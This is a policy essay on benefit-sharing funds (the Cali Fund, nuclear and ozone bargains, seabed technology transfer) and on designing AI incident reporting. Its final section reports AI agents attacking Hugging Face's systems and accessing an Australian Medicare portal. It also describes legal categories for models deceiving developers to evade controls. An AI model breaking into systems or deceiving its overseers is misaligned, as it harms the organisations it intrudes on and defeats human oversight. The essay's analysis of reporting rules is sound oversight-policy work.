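In 2022 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that users of sequence data should share the benefits through a common fund. They settled the outline two years later in Cali, Colombia, and launched the Cali Fund on 25 February 2025. In the decision that sets the fund's terms, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), they dropped the attempt to trace sequences into products and instead asked companies for money based on their industry and size.

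The decision lists sectors that may benefit from sequence data: pharmaceuticals, food supplements, cosmetics, animal and plant breeding, biotechnology, sequencing equipment, and information and scientific services related to sequence data, "including artificial intelligence". A company in one of these sectors that uses sequence data, directly or indirectly, should pay if its three-year averages exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Public databases, universities and public research institutes need not pay. The rate, which the decision calls "indicative", is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue.

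The decision doesn't specify who chooses between the two rates, so a company would presumably pick the lower charge. The revenue rate is cheaper for any company whose profit is more than 10% of its revenue.

| Company (invented) | Revenue | Profit | 1% of profit | 0.1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large drug company | $50 billion | $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| Seed company with thin margins | $10 billion | $500 million | $5 million | $10 million |
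| Young biotechnology company, $25 million in assets | $60 million | none | nothing | $60,000 |

At least half the money should go to needs that Indigenous peoples and local communities identify for themselves, where national circumstances and laws allow. The rest is mainly for conservation and scientific capacity in developing countries. A company that pays receives a certificate confirming that it has shared its monetary benefits fairly for that year and that nothing more is expected of it under the mechanism.

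There is no agreed definition of sequence data. A Mondaq summary of a British industry webinar lists DNA and RNA as one draft group, proteins as another, and metabolites (the small molecules that cells make) as a third. A company that works only with protein structures can't yet tell whether the Fund's terms apply to it.

### $10,588 against a hoped-for $1 billion a year

A preparatory document mentioned income of $1 billion a year for the Fund, according to *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (AFP, in The Straits Times, October 2026). *From Global Biodiversity Commitments to Local Action* (Makowska-Curran, 2026) identifies 21,690 eligible companies in 100 countries and estimates that the Fund would collect about $3.65 billion a year if all of them paid at the suggested rates. Its lower estimate, which allows for uneven participation and for differences in how much companies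 use sequence data, is $929 million. Van Vooren and Gevrenova report that a draft study from the Convention's secretariat gives a range of $5 million to $1 billion, with the upper end attainable only if the rules become much clearer.

By 10 November 2026, more than 20 months after the launch, the Fund had received $10,588, according to Asianet Newsable. That is about 0.001% of what it was supposed to raise in one year, and as much as the large drug company in the table would owe every two hours.

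The Cali Fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026) confirms that the first contribution arrived in 2025. The later totals come from press reports, which are consistent with each other. In October, AFP counted $7,085 from three companies and pledges of $3,571 from two more, or $10,656 in all, so the pledges seem to have arrived almost in full by November.

The first company to pay into the Fund was TierraViva AI, a British start-up that applies AI to public sequence data. It wrote in a letter of November 2025 that it was below the threshold at which the Fund asks companies to pay, and was giving $1,000 to show its commitment (TierraViva AI, 2025). Two other small firms, Prozomix of Britain and E-BIOM of Belgium, gave $5,000 and $1,085. No large drug, seed or biotechnology company had paid.

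The shortage also affects the Fund's administration. Under the decision, the Fund must pay for running the mechanism, but there was no money to set up its secretariat in 2025, so staff on part-time loan from the Convention did the work.

### Why companies have not paid

A company that pays alone bears a cost that its competitors avoid, as Juliette Landry of the Paris think tank IDDRI told AFP. The cost is modest (0.5% of profit for the large drug company), but the company's shareholders get almost nothing in return. African and Latin American countries wanted a legally binding mechanism in 2024 but did not get one, according to the campaign network IPC for Food Sovereignty (2024). The European Union still opposed compulsory payments and binding minimum amounts in October 2026, according to News.at's *UNO-Artenschutzkonferenz*.

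The decision invites governments to pass national laws or create incentives. Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet told AFP that no country had such legislation or was discussing it. The British government tried persuasion. It offered AstraZeneca the chance to be a "frontrunner" in committing money, but emails described in Carbon Brief's *Revealed* show that the company did not take up the offer.

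The Fund can't deny sequence data to companies that refuse to pay. The secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity lists open and free access to the data among the mechanism's goals, so a company that has paid $50 million downloads the same files as one that has paid nothing. The only difference is that the payer gets a certificate, which lifts an expectation it was already free to ignore. Companies that don't use sequence data are exempt, so a company can also avoid paying by claiming that it doesn't. According to IPC for Food Sovereignty, negotiators removed a clause that would have made companies demonstrate this. Because downloads are anonymous, it is hard for anyone else to prove that a company does use the data.

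Companies worry more about paying twice. The decision does not change national laws and only invites governments to align them with the Fund. Covington's *The Cali Fund and Why Legal Certainty Matters for Life Sciences R&D* (2025) describes a company that pays the Fund and then faces another demand from the country of origin, perhaps after investing tens of millions of dollars in a product. Britain, Chile, Germany and other countries have formed a group that wants companies to "pay once, comply everywhere".

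Siva Thambisetty, a law professor at the London School of Economics, doubts that legal uncertainty is the main reason for the empty fund. In remarks to Dialogue Earth reported by El Espectador, she argued that only a binding agreement can provide real certainty, and that companies tend to avoid one. She seems to be right that uncertainty is secondary. Protection from national claims would remove a reason not to pay, but a company that faces no such claims can already use the data for free. Countries with working laws also have little reason to give them up. India has collected about $4.2 million a year under its own system and would be trading that for a share of a nearly empty fund.

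The pharmaceutical industry also objects to basing the charge on total revenue. Guilherme Cintra of the industry's international federation argued that this could be disproportionate because companies develop some medicines without sequence data, as Mediafax's *Un fond mondial trebuia să strângă un miliard de dolari* reports. Suppose only $5 billion of the large drug company's $50 billion in revenue comes from products that relied on such data. Its $50 million payment is then 1% of the relevant sales instead of 0.1%, and a rival with the same revenue that used sequence data for every product would pay the same amount.

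This complaint about fairness is reasonable, but charging only for the relevant products would require someone to trace the data into them. The seed pool tried something similar and collected very little. A low rate on everything is cruder but much easier to calculate from published accounts, and it could raise a lot of money. UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against annual $1bn target* reports a calculation by the research group Zero Carbon Analytics that the 15 largest drug companies would have owed $756 million on their 2025 results. Their combined profit was about $161 billion, so they would have owed about $1.6 billion at the profit rate.

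### What Yerevan left for 2028

The parties met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Under the 2024 decision, this meeting was to set the thresholds and rates, the formula for dividing the money and the method for reviewing the Fund's effectiveness. The meeting confirmed the 1% and 0.1% rates, but only as a recommendation, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17*. Negotiators still have to decide which companies should pay, how to calculate what they owe, how to hold databases accountable and how to distribute the money, according to Asianet Newsable. They will try again in Quito in 2028, when the parties are also due to carry out the first review.

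Egypt, speaking partly for African states, proposed a new database, and the EU objected that it would be expensive and duplicate existing structures. Before the meeting, more than 70 developing countries had protested because an agreement between UN bodies described payments to the Fund as "donations". El Espectador quotes David Castro Garro of Peru's environment ministry as saying that royalties are completely different from donations, and that benefit sharing is an obligation and a right of countries, not charity. If the payments are donations, a country has no claim against a company that stops making them.

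Companies and provider countries are waiting for each other. Companies want assurance that a certificate will satisfy national authorities. Ramakrishnan asks how governments can be expected to go further when databases don't even record where a sequence came from. June Rubis, who represents Asia's Indigenous peoples and local communities on the steering committee, sees some benefit in the delay. She would worry more if money came quickly and the rules for distributing it then became rigid.

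### Charging states instead: the High Seas Treaty

Governments adopted the High Seas Treaty in 2023, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers genetic material from waters beyond any country's jurisdiction, as well as sequence data from that material. No state can claim sovereignty over the material, so there is no provider to negotiate with and no national access law to cause double payment.

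At first, the treaty charges governments. Each developed country that joins must pay a special fund half as much as its assessed contribution to the treaty's budget every year. If the budget were $10 million and developed members covered $8 million of it, the special fund would receive $4 million. The members can later replace this with another system, such as payments when a product reaches a set stage, a percentage of sales, or a fee based on a country's level of activity. If they can't reach consensus, a three-quarters majority can decide, although a country may delay the new terms for itself by up to four years.

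The treaty also requires scientists to notify an online clearing house before they collect material at sea, so that its origin is recorded from the start. The clearing house issues an identifier for the samples and the data derived from them. Databases under members' jurisdiction must report every two years on access to that material. These reports give totals, so they show how much people use the data but not which companies use it.

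| | Nagoya Protocol | Cali Fund | High Seas Treaty, initial terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | the user of a sample | large companies in listed sectors | developed member states |
| What sets the amount | a negotiated contract | total profit or revenue | the state's budget assessment |
| Is payment compulsory? | yes, where national law requires it | no | yes |
| Does anyone have to trace the material? | yes | no | no |

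The initial charge is more dependable than the Cali Fund's because members are legally required to pay it, whether or not any company can be found. But the sums are small, and taxpayers pay them unless governments recover the money from the companies that profit.

### What remains possible after open release

A contract made before release can still require payment for a published gene sequence or an open-weight AI model (one whose weights anyone can download), but only from the parties who sign it. A database can require registration for new files, though this works poorly once copies circulate elsewhere.

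Governments can also make payment a condition of something they still control, such as their own purchases of medicines. Suppose the large drug company makes $200 million a year in profit on sales to a national health service. If the health service bought only from companies with a Cali Fund certificate, the company would be better off paying its $50 million than losing those sales, even though the sequences remained free. A smaller buyer whose orders brought in $20 million in profit could not make paying worthwhile on its own, but several such buyers could do so together. Governments would have to accept some risk of higher prices or lost supplies, and apply the rule to all competing companies so that none gained by refusing.

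AI makes tracing even harder. A developer can train a model on millions of public sequences and sell access to it, and a customer can then use the model to design a protein without downloading any sequences. The Fund's list of sectors already includes AI services related to sequence data, so a large developer of such a model should pay even if no one can tell which sequences the model relied on, although, as with the drug companies, nothing yet requires it to.

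## Offering technology in return for restraint: nuclear energy and the ozone layer

The Cali Fund asks companies to pay for data they already have. A state that still controls a technology is in a stronger position, because it can set terms before sharing it and can ask for restraint instead of money. Nuclear suppliers have offered reactors and training to countries that renounce nuclear weapons, and industrial countries have paid poorer ones to give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. An attempt to give developing countries deep-seabed mining technology collapsed before anyone had to share it.

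### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations, that the nuclear powers help other countries use nuclear energy for electricity, medicine and farming. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"* (Brown, 2012) describes its purpose as improving security by reducing the incentives to seek nuclear weapons. The agency was meant to promote civil nuclear energy and check that nobody misused it.

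The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has about 190 parties, made this a formal bargain. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text as the UN's disarmament office publishes it, contains these main promises:

- Under Article I, the states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may not give such weapons to anyone or help other states make them.
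- Under Article II, all other parties promise not to receive or make them.
- Under Article III, those other parties accept IAEA inspections, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. Exporters may supply such material, and the equipment for processing it, only under safeguards.
- Article IV confirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

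The nuclear-armed states also promised in Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament, and many other states regard this promise as part of what they get in return for their own restraint.

Article IV sets no amount, price or date for sharing nuclear technology, and it does not require any state to build a reactor for another. Most large nuclear projects depend on separate deals between governments. The IAEA runs a smaller technical cooperation programme, funded mainly by voluntary contributions, that provides training, equipment and experts for work such as treating cancer, controlling insect pests and planning power stations.

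Under safeguards, a state reports what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors check these records against the material and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They try to detect any loss large enough for a bomb, which the IAEA puts at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. If the IAEA's board finds a breach, it reports the state to the UN Security Council and may also stop the agency's assistance and ask for materials and equipment back.

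Inspectors can see what a state does with its nuclear material but not what it intends to do later, and a country that enriches its own reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment work needed for a weapon. About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Removing 800 of the other atoms leaves fuel for a power station, which is 3.5% uranium-235. Removing another 192 leaves 8 atoms, 7 of them uranium-235. That is 87.5%, and in practice a warhead needs at least 80%. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, but most of the work still goes into making the reactor fuel.

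The treaty permits this work if it is peaceful and under safeguards. A party may also leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, doubts that the system could trigger a response quickly enough after a state diverted material, and notes that governments disagree on what to do about suspected violators. Iran, a party to the treaty, long defended its enrichment programme as a peaceful right. Israel and the United States attacked the programme in June 2025 (Belfer Center, 2025).

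### How India used a Canadian reactor

In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to give India a research reactor as foreign aid. The United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed, and CIRUS, as it was called, started up near Bombay in 1960. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement gave nobody the right to inspect it. India also built a plant to separate plutonium from the spent fuel, and on 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS.

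India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied that it had broken its promise. The claim had some basis at the time, because American and Soviet engineers had studied using nuclear blasts to dig canals, and the NPT has an article on peaceful explosions. But Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would treat any explosion as a breach. India had never joined the NPT, so it did not violate the treaty.

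Canada suspended its nuclear aid within days of India's 1974 nuclear test and ended cooperation in 1976. India kept the reactor, the plutonium and its trained scientists. Exporting countries then agreed on common rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the United States made nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of the buyer's nuclear facilities, including those the buyer had built itself, and the Group adopted the same condition in 1992.

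The suppliers later made an exception for India. In July 2005 the United States agreed to sell it reactor parts and fuel, although India had nuclear weapons and remained outside the NPT. Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), attributes the deal mainly to the American wish for a partner against China. The Nuclear Suppliers Group approved the exception in 2008, and Canada signed a new nuclear cooperation agreement with India in 2010. A country considering its own weapons programme could reasonably conclude that it would get its supplies back after a few decades if it were a useful enough partner.

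### Does civil help spread the bomb?

Political scientists have looked for a general pattern beyond the single case of CIRUS. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. An earlier version of the analysis, in his dissertation, used Cox regression to estimate how much each factor changed the risk over time that a country would start a weapons programme.

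Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical cooperation, which they call the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. They linked aid for the fuel cycle, which includes making reactor fuel and handling it after use, to the pursuit of weapons. This is awkward for the NPT because technical cooperation is one of the benefits states receive for their restraint.

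In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller asked more narrowly whether countries that run or build nuclear power stations are more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons. He examined each country in each year from 1954 to 2000. The last column of the table is calculated from his percentages.

| Countries counted as having nuclear energy | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme without nuclear energy | Yearly chance with it | Starts in countries with nuclear energy |
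|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.25% | 0.17% | 1 of 15 |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% | 4 of 15 |

Countries with nuclear energy appear more likely to start weapons programmes under the broader definition, but slightly less likely under the narrower one. The whole difference comes from three programmes that began while a reactor was still under construction. One of these was Iran's, although work on its reactor had stopped by then. When Miller excluded Iran, the apparent link between nuclear energy and weapons programmes was no longer close to statistical significance.

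Countries with nuclear power also tend to be richer and more industrial, which itself makes a weapons programme easier. Miller used logistic regression, which estimates how one factor changes the odds of an event while holding others constant. None of his nine versions showed a statistically significant effect of nuclear energy. On the broader definition, with industry and income held constant, nuclear energy raised the odds of starting a programme by 40%, while industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven. As a rough illustration, a 40% increase would raise a yearly chance of 0.20% to 0.28%, and the chance that a country starts a programme within 30 years from about 6% to about 8%.

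Nuclear energy made little clear difference to success either. Among states that sought the bomb after 1954, four of the nine with a nuclear energy programme obtained it, as did three of the eight without one. Counting North Korea as having an energy programme would change these figures to five of ten and two of seven. With so few cases, Miller's failure to find a clear effect is weak evidence that none exists, as he partly concedes. However, 28 countries had built or begun building nuclear power stations and never pursued a weapon, which counts against the view that power stations commonly lead to bombs.

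Miller attributes the result to politics. Power stations attract inspectors and foreign intelligence services, and most countries that run them need imported fuel, which suppliers can cut off. When he wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. In the 1970s the United States also stopped or imposed conditions on exports of enrichment and plutonium-separation plants to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Israel, North Korea and Syria avoided much of this attention by working in secret without power stations.

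Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Fuhrmann includes training, research reactors and agreements that led to nothing. More than 20 countries in his data signed an agreement about nuclear power and never began building a power station. CIRUS was a research reactor, so Fuhrmann's measure includes it and Miller's does not. Both studies could be right, because training and uninspected research reactors may raise the risk, while large power stations that depend on imported fuel may add little to it.

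The direction of causation is also uncertain. Fuhrmann's dissertation found that states already pursuing weapons were more likely than others to receive civil technology, and that states that had legally renounced weapons were less likely to. Some of the link between help and weapons may therefore come from weapon-seekers looking for help. The second finding also runs against the purpose of the NPT, which was supposed to reward states that renounced the bomb. According to Fuhrmann, suppliers mostly helped their allies and the enemies of their enemies. Hymans (2011) argues that civil cooperation may often slow a developing country's progress toward being able to build weapons, so the studies don't agree on whether civil help makes weapons more likely on average.

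### The Montreal Protocol's package

In the 1970s and 1980s, factories used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These gases rise into the upper atmosphere, where their chlorine destroys ozone, which filters out much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. A country that gives up CFCs protects all countries equally, so each is tempted to leave the cuts to others. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required parties to cut their use of CFCs. China and India initially stayed out because they expected to need cheap refrigerants for hundreds of millions of households.

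Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year. Later revisions required developed countries to end nearly all their use of CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. During the delay, richer countries could develop the substitutes and pay for the early mistakes.

In London in 1990, the parties added the Multilateral Fund, to which developed countries contribute according to the UN's scale of assessments. It covers developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of complying with the Protocol. Developed and developing countries each hold seven of the 14 seats on the committee that approves projects, so neither group can decide alone what counts as an extra cost. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

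Article 4 bans trade in the controlled substances with countries outside the Protocol, and restricts imports of products that contain them, such as refrigerators. An outsider is exempt from the ban if it shows that it observes the same limits. The ban mattered more as membership grew, because a country that stayed out had fewer places to buy CFCs or sell its refrigerators.

The combination of payments and trade restrictions was important. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 100 and brings it benefits worth 20. The Fund pays 60, and staying outside would cost the country 30 in lost trade. Joining then leaves the country 20 worse off, compared with 30 if it stays outside. With only the payment or only the trade restrictions, it would do better to stay outside.

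| What the Protocol offers | Result of joining | Result of staying out | The country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither money nor a trade ban | −80 | 0 | stays out |
| Money only | −20 | 0 | stays out |
| Trade ban only | −80 | −30 | stays out |
| Both | −20 | −30 | joins |

A payment of more than 80 would also work without a trade ban, but would cost the donors more. A very harsh ban could get countries to join without any payment, though poor countries would have good reason to call it coercion.

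### What the Fund pays for

Suppose a refrigerator factory in a developing country uses 50 tonnes of CFCs a year and wants to switch to hydrocarbons, which don't harm the ozone layer but catch fire easily. The factory needs new foam machines, ventilation and gas alarms. The Fund helps cover higher running costs, but only for a limited time, here one year. It doesn't pay for added capacity or for the share of a factory that belongs to owners in developed countries.

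| Item (invented figures) | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment and safety systems | $800,000 |
| Less: equipment that expands capacity | −$150,000 |
| Training and trial runs | $50,000 |
| Higher running costs for one year | $60,000 |
| Eligible extra cost | $760,000 |
| Less: 25% share of a European owner | −$190,000 |
| Grant | $570,000 |

The grant comes to $11.40 for each kilogram of yearly CFC use that it ends. The Fund's limit for household refrigerator projects in the 1990s was $13.76 a kilogram, so the project would have qualified. The company and its European owner pay the other $340,000 of the $910,000 total. The factory has to destroy or disable the old CFC equipment so that it can't switch back or sell the machines.

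By August 2026 the Multilateral Fund had provided $4.5 billion in grants for 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The grants averaged about $425,000 per project, and their total was about 120 times what the Plant Treaty's fund had received by 2025. Governments pay the Multilateral Fund directly, so nobody has to trace a chemical into a product. The donors also benefit from every tonne of CFCs that a developing country does not release, while a seed company gains little from a farming project it helps fund.

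The parties set a new budget every three years, after a technical panel estimates what developing countries need in order to comply. The budget rose from $160 million for 1991–93 to $965 million for 2024–26, according to the Multilateral Fund. Much of the later work concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed to reduce them too. The parties were due to negotiate the 2027–29 budget in November 2026, according to IISD.

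### When a country falls behind

Parties report their production and use of the chemicals each year. If the figures show a breach, or a government admits it will miss a deadline, a committee of ten parties works out a plan with it. The meeting of all parties may then offer help, issue a caution or suspend the country's rights under the Protocol, including its trading rights and access to funding.

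Developing countries obtained a safeguard of their own. Article 5 states that their ability to comply depends on the promised money and technology. A developing country that has done all it can and still cannot comply because this support has not arrived may notify the secretariat. Other parties may not start the non-compliance procedure against it until the next meeting of the parties has considered the case. The nuclear bargain has no such rule, and a country disappointed with the civil assistance it receives remains bound by Article II.

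Russia tested the procedure in 1995, when it said that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals and supported international funding to help it stop production. The money came mainly from the Global Environment Facility, because Russia did not count as a developing country. Russian production ended in 2000, almost five years late. Some patience was sensible, because Russia could legally have continued production if it had been expelled.

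The Fund later moved from paying for changes at single factories towards agreements with developing countries on national phase-outs, which it pays for in instalments. For example, a country due to receive five instalments of 20 each might save 15 by letting its factories use CFCs for another year. If doing so would lose it an instalment, it is better off complying. The Fund can no longer make this threat after the last instalment, and compliance with the Protocol then depends on the trade rules and on the old equipment no longer existing.

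The reporting system has failed at least once. Scientists announced in 2018 that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used mainly in foam, had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. Later studies traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again. Monitoring stations in scientific programmes outside the Protocol had detected the rise, which the official reports and the Fund's project checks had missed. The Fund's committee agreed to pilot projects to improve atmospheric monitoring, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

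### Seabed mining: a duty to hand over technology

In the 1970s, companies from several industrial countries tested ways to collect metal-rich nodules from the deep ocean floor. The UN General Assembly had declared in 1970 that the seabed beyond national limits was the common heritage of mankind. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention therefore set up the International Seabed Authority to license mining, and the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would own. A company applying for a licence had to survey an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve one site for the Enterprise or a developing country.

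The Enterprise had no mining technology. Article 5 of the Convention's Annex III therefore required each licensed company to promise to supply its technology to the Enterprise, on "fair and reasonable commercial terms", if the Enterprise could not find equivalent technology on the open market. A developing country that planned to mine a reserved site could claim the same. The company could use somebody else's technology only if it obtained a written assurance that the owner would supply it too. The duty was to last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

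The United States voted against the Convention, and Britain and West Germany did not sign it. They objected to the technology provisions because a company would have to equip a competitor, possibly at a price that an arbitrator chose, and because they feared a precedent for other negotiations. They also objected to limits on production and to a provision that could let later amendments bind states that had not agreed to them.

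Supporters could reasonably answer that the companies would receive a commercial price, and that a reserved site is of little use to a country that can't mine it. But the drafters needed the cooperation of companies that thought they had an alternative. A 1980 US law let American companies mine with a national licence, and other industrial countries had passed similar laws. A licence from the Authority offered a more secure legal title, but the companies apparently didn't think it was worth the conditions attached.

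By late 1993 the Convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect, nearly all from developing countries. Those countries would have had to run the Authority and the Enterprise without most of the states that had the money and technology. Metal prices had also fallen, and nobody was mining the seabed commercially, so the technology clause was worth less than it had seemed in 1982. In July 1994, governments adopted an agreement that cancelled the clause. The Enterprise and developing countries must instead seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If that fails, the Authority may ask companies and their governments to help them get it, in ways that protect intellectual property.

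The 1994 agreement took effect at the same time as the Convention, so no company ever had to transfer technology under the original clause. Germany, Japan and Britain joined within a few years. The United States signed the new agreement but has never ratified the Convention.

### What a supplier can take back

| | Nuclear bargain | Ozone regime | Seabed clause of 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What recipients get | reactors, fuel, training | money and equipment for replacing chemicals | mining technology at a commercial price |
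| When they get it | when a supplier or the IAEA agrees to provide it | during the change, often in instalments | after a company has a licence and the open market has failed |
| What they promise | no nuclear weapons | to phase out the chemicals by set dates | no specific restraint |
| Checks | inspections and material accounts | yearly reports, project checks, air measurements | arbitration over the supplier's terms |
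| What suppliers can withdraw | future fuel, parts and services | future instalments and trading rights | little once they have shared the know-how |

A country that supplies nuclear fuel has leverage for as long as the customer needs more and can't get it elsewhere, but a country that trains nuclear scientists has almost none once the training is finished. Canada could stop sending equipment to India in 1974, but it could not recover the plutonium or the skills India already had. Some proposals for AI are modeled on the nuclear bargain, and under these too, a supplier could withdraw a continuing service but not the knowledge it had already shared.

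The ozone regime depends less than the nuclear regime on the threat of withdrawing benefits, because the technology it provides makes it cheaper to give up CFCs. A factory with new hydrocarbon equipment has little reason to buy CFCs again, especially when few suppliers remain. Nuclear training, by contrast, also makes it cheaper to build a weapon, so the supplier has to monitor the recipient indefinitely.

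Late delivery can also undermine a bargain. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme, and in return the United States agreed to arrange for it to receive two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. An American-led consortium began construction in 2002 but stopped the following year, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. By then North Korea had waited about nine years without receiving either reactor. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

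## Setting up the sharing of AI incidents, test results and safety research

A warning about a dangerous AI failure loses much of its value within days, so it is a poor bargaining tool, unlike reactor fuel, which a supplier can withhold until its customer keeps a promise. The closest precedents are the reporting systems for disease outbreaks and air safety. Designers of a similar system for AI must decide which events count, who must report them, to whom and how fast, what protection the reporter gets, and what the recipient owes in return.

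Sharing is worthwhile mainly because serious failures are rare at any one company. Suppose each of six developers has a certain kind of failure once every three years on average. A developer that learns only from its own failures waits about three years for its first case. If all six share what they find, one of them reports a case every six months on average, and the others can correct their systems before they fail in the same way.

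### Which events count, and who must report them

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its result. The AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

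The EU will require providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report these incidents to national authorities, but it has postponed its rules for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

The duty already in force requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for these reports. It also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

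California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its list of "critical safety incidents" is narrower. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Deception by a model counts even if nobody is harmed, provided the model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

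The two lists would often treat the same event differently. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) broke into a company's servers without injuring anyone, its developer might well have to report a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code. In California, the developer would probably not have to report the break-in unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

The table compares the two sets of rules with the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026.

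| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | US-China channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | developers that signed | developers above the training threshold | the two governments |
| To whom | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | the state's Office of Emergency Services | each other |
| Time limit | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | "promptly" |
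| Follow-up | updates at least every 4 weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution | optional amendments | none published |
| Maximum fine | under the Act, 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers | none published |

Neither law requires developers to report near misses as such. The code calls only for data on near misses connected with an incident that has already happened. This is a gap, because a near miss can reveal the same flaw as an accident, as the United Airlines crew's narrow escape did in 1974. But a developer whose agents carry out 10 million tasks a day would face 100 alarms a day even if only one task in 100,000 looked suspicious. Compulsory reports on all of them would make the important ones hard to find. A voluntary system like NASA's, with some reward for using it, seems better.

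California has a partial substitute. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Because these filings are routine, like monthly grain figures, submitting one does not in itself suggest a problem.

Employees and members of the public also see failures. California's emergency office must accept reports from the public, and SB 53 protects safety employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. Both provisions raise the chance that someone will discover an incident a developer has kept quiet.

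### Whom to tell

Under both laws, reports go to authorities in the law's own jurisdiction. California's office may pass them to the federal government. The European Commission may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators with which it has a confidentiality agreement. Neither has to warn a foreign government whose systems an AI agent has entered, so that government depends on the developer to tell it.

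No organization receives AI incident reports from around the world the way WHO receives reports of outbreaks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a database of AI incidents drawn from news articles. In 2025 it also published a common reporting format with 29 items. A shared format would let authorities combine their records, but it doesn't require anyone to send them.

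A developer may also be more open with a body that cannot fine it. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced models but do not regulate their developers, so either could take NASA's role. However, neither can compel companies to report. Governments could require developers to report any actual harm to a regulator and let them report near misses to the testing body, which would remove names before sharing the lessons.

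### Two cases against a 24-hour rule

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. A rule requiring developers to report an incident within 24 hours of learning that their model was involved would have given OpenAI until 21 July, ten days after the attack began and five days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

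A duty to investigate might have helped more than a shorter deadline. Under the health regime, WHO asks governments to check reports from unofficial sources. A similar centre for AI could have asked every large developer on 16 July whether its agents were involved and required an answer the next day. OpenAI might have replied only that it did not know yet, but it would have had to start looking by then.

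In the other case, OpenAI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI knew of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The deadlines below are ranges because OpenAI could have learned of the access on any day in August.

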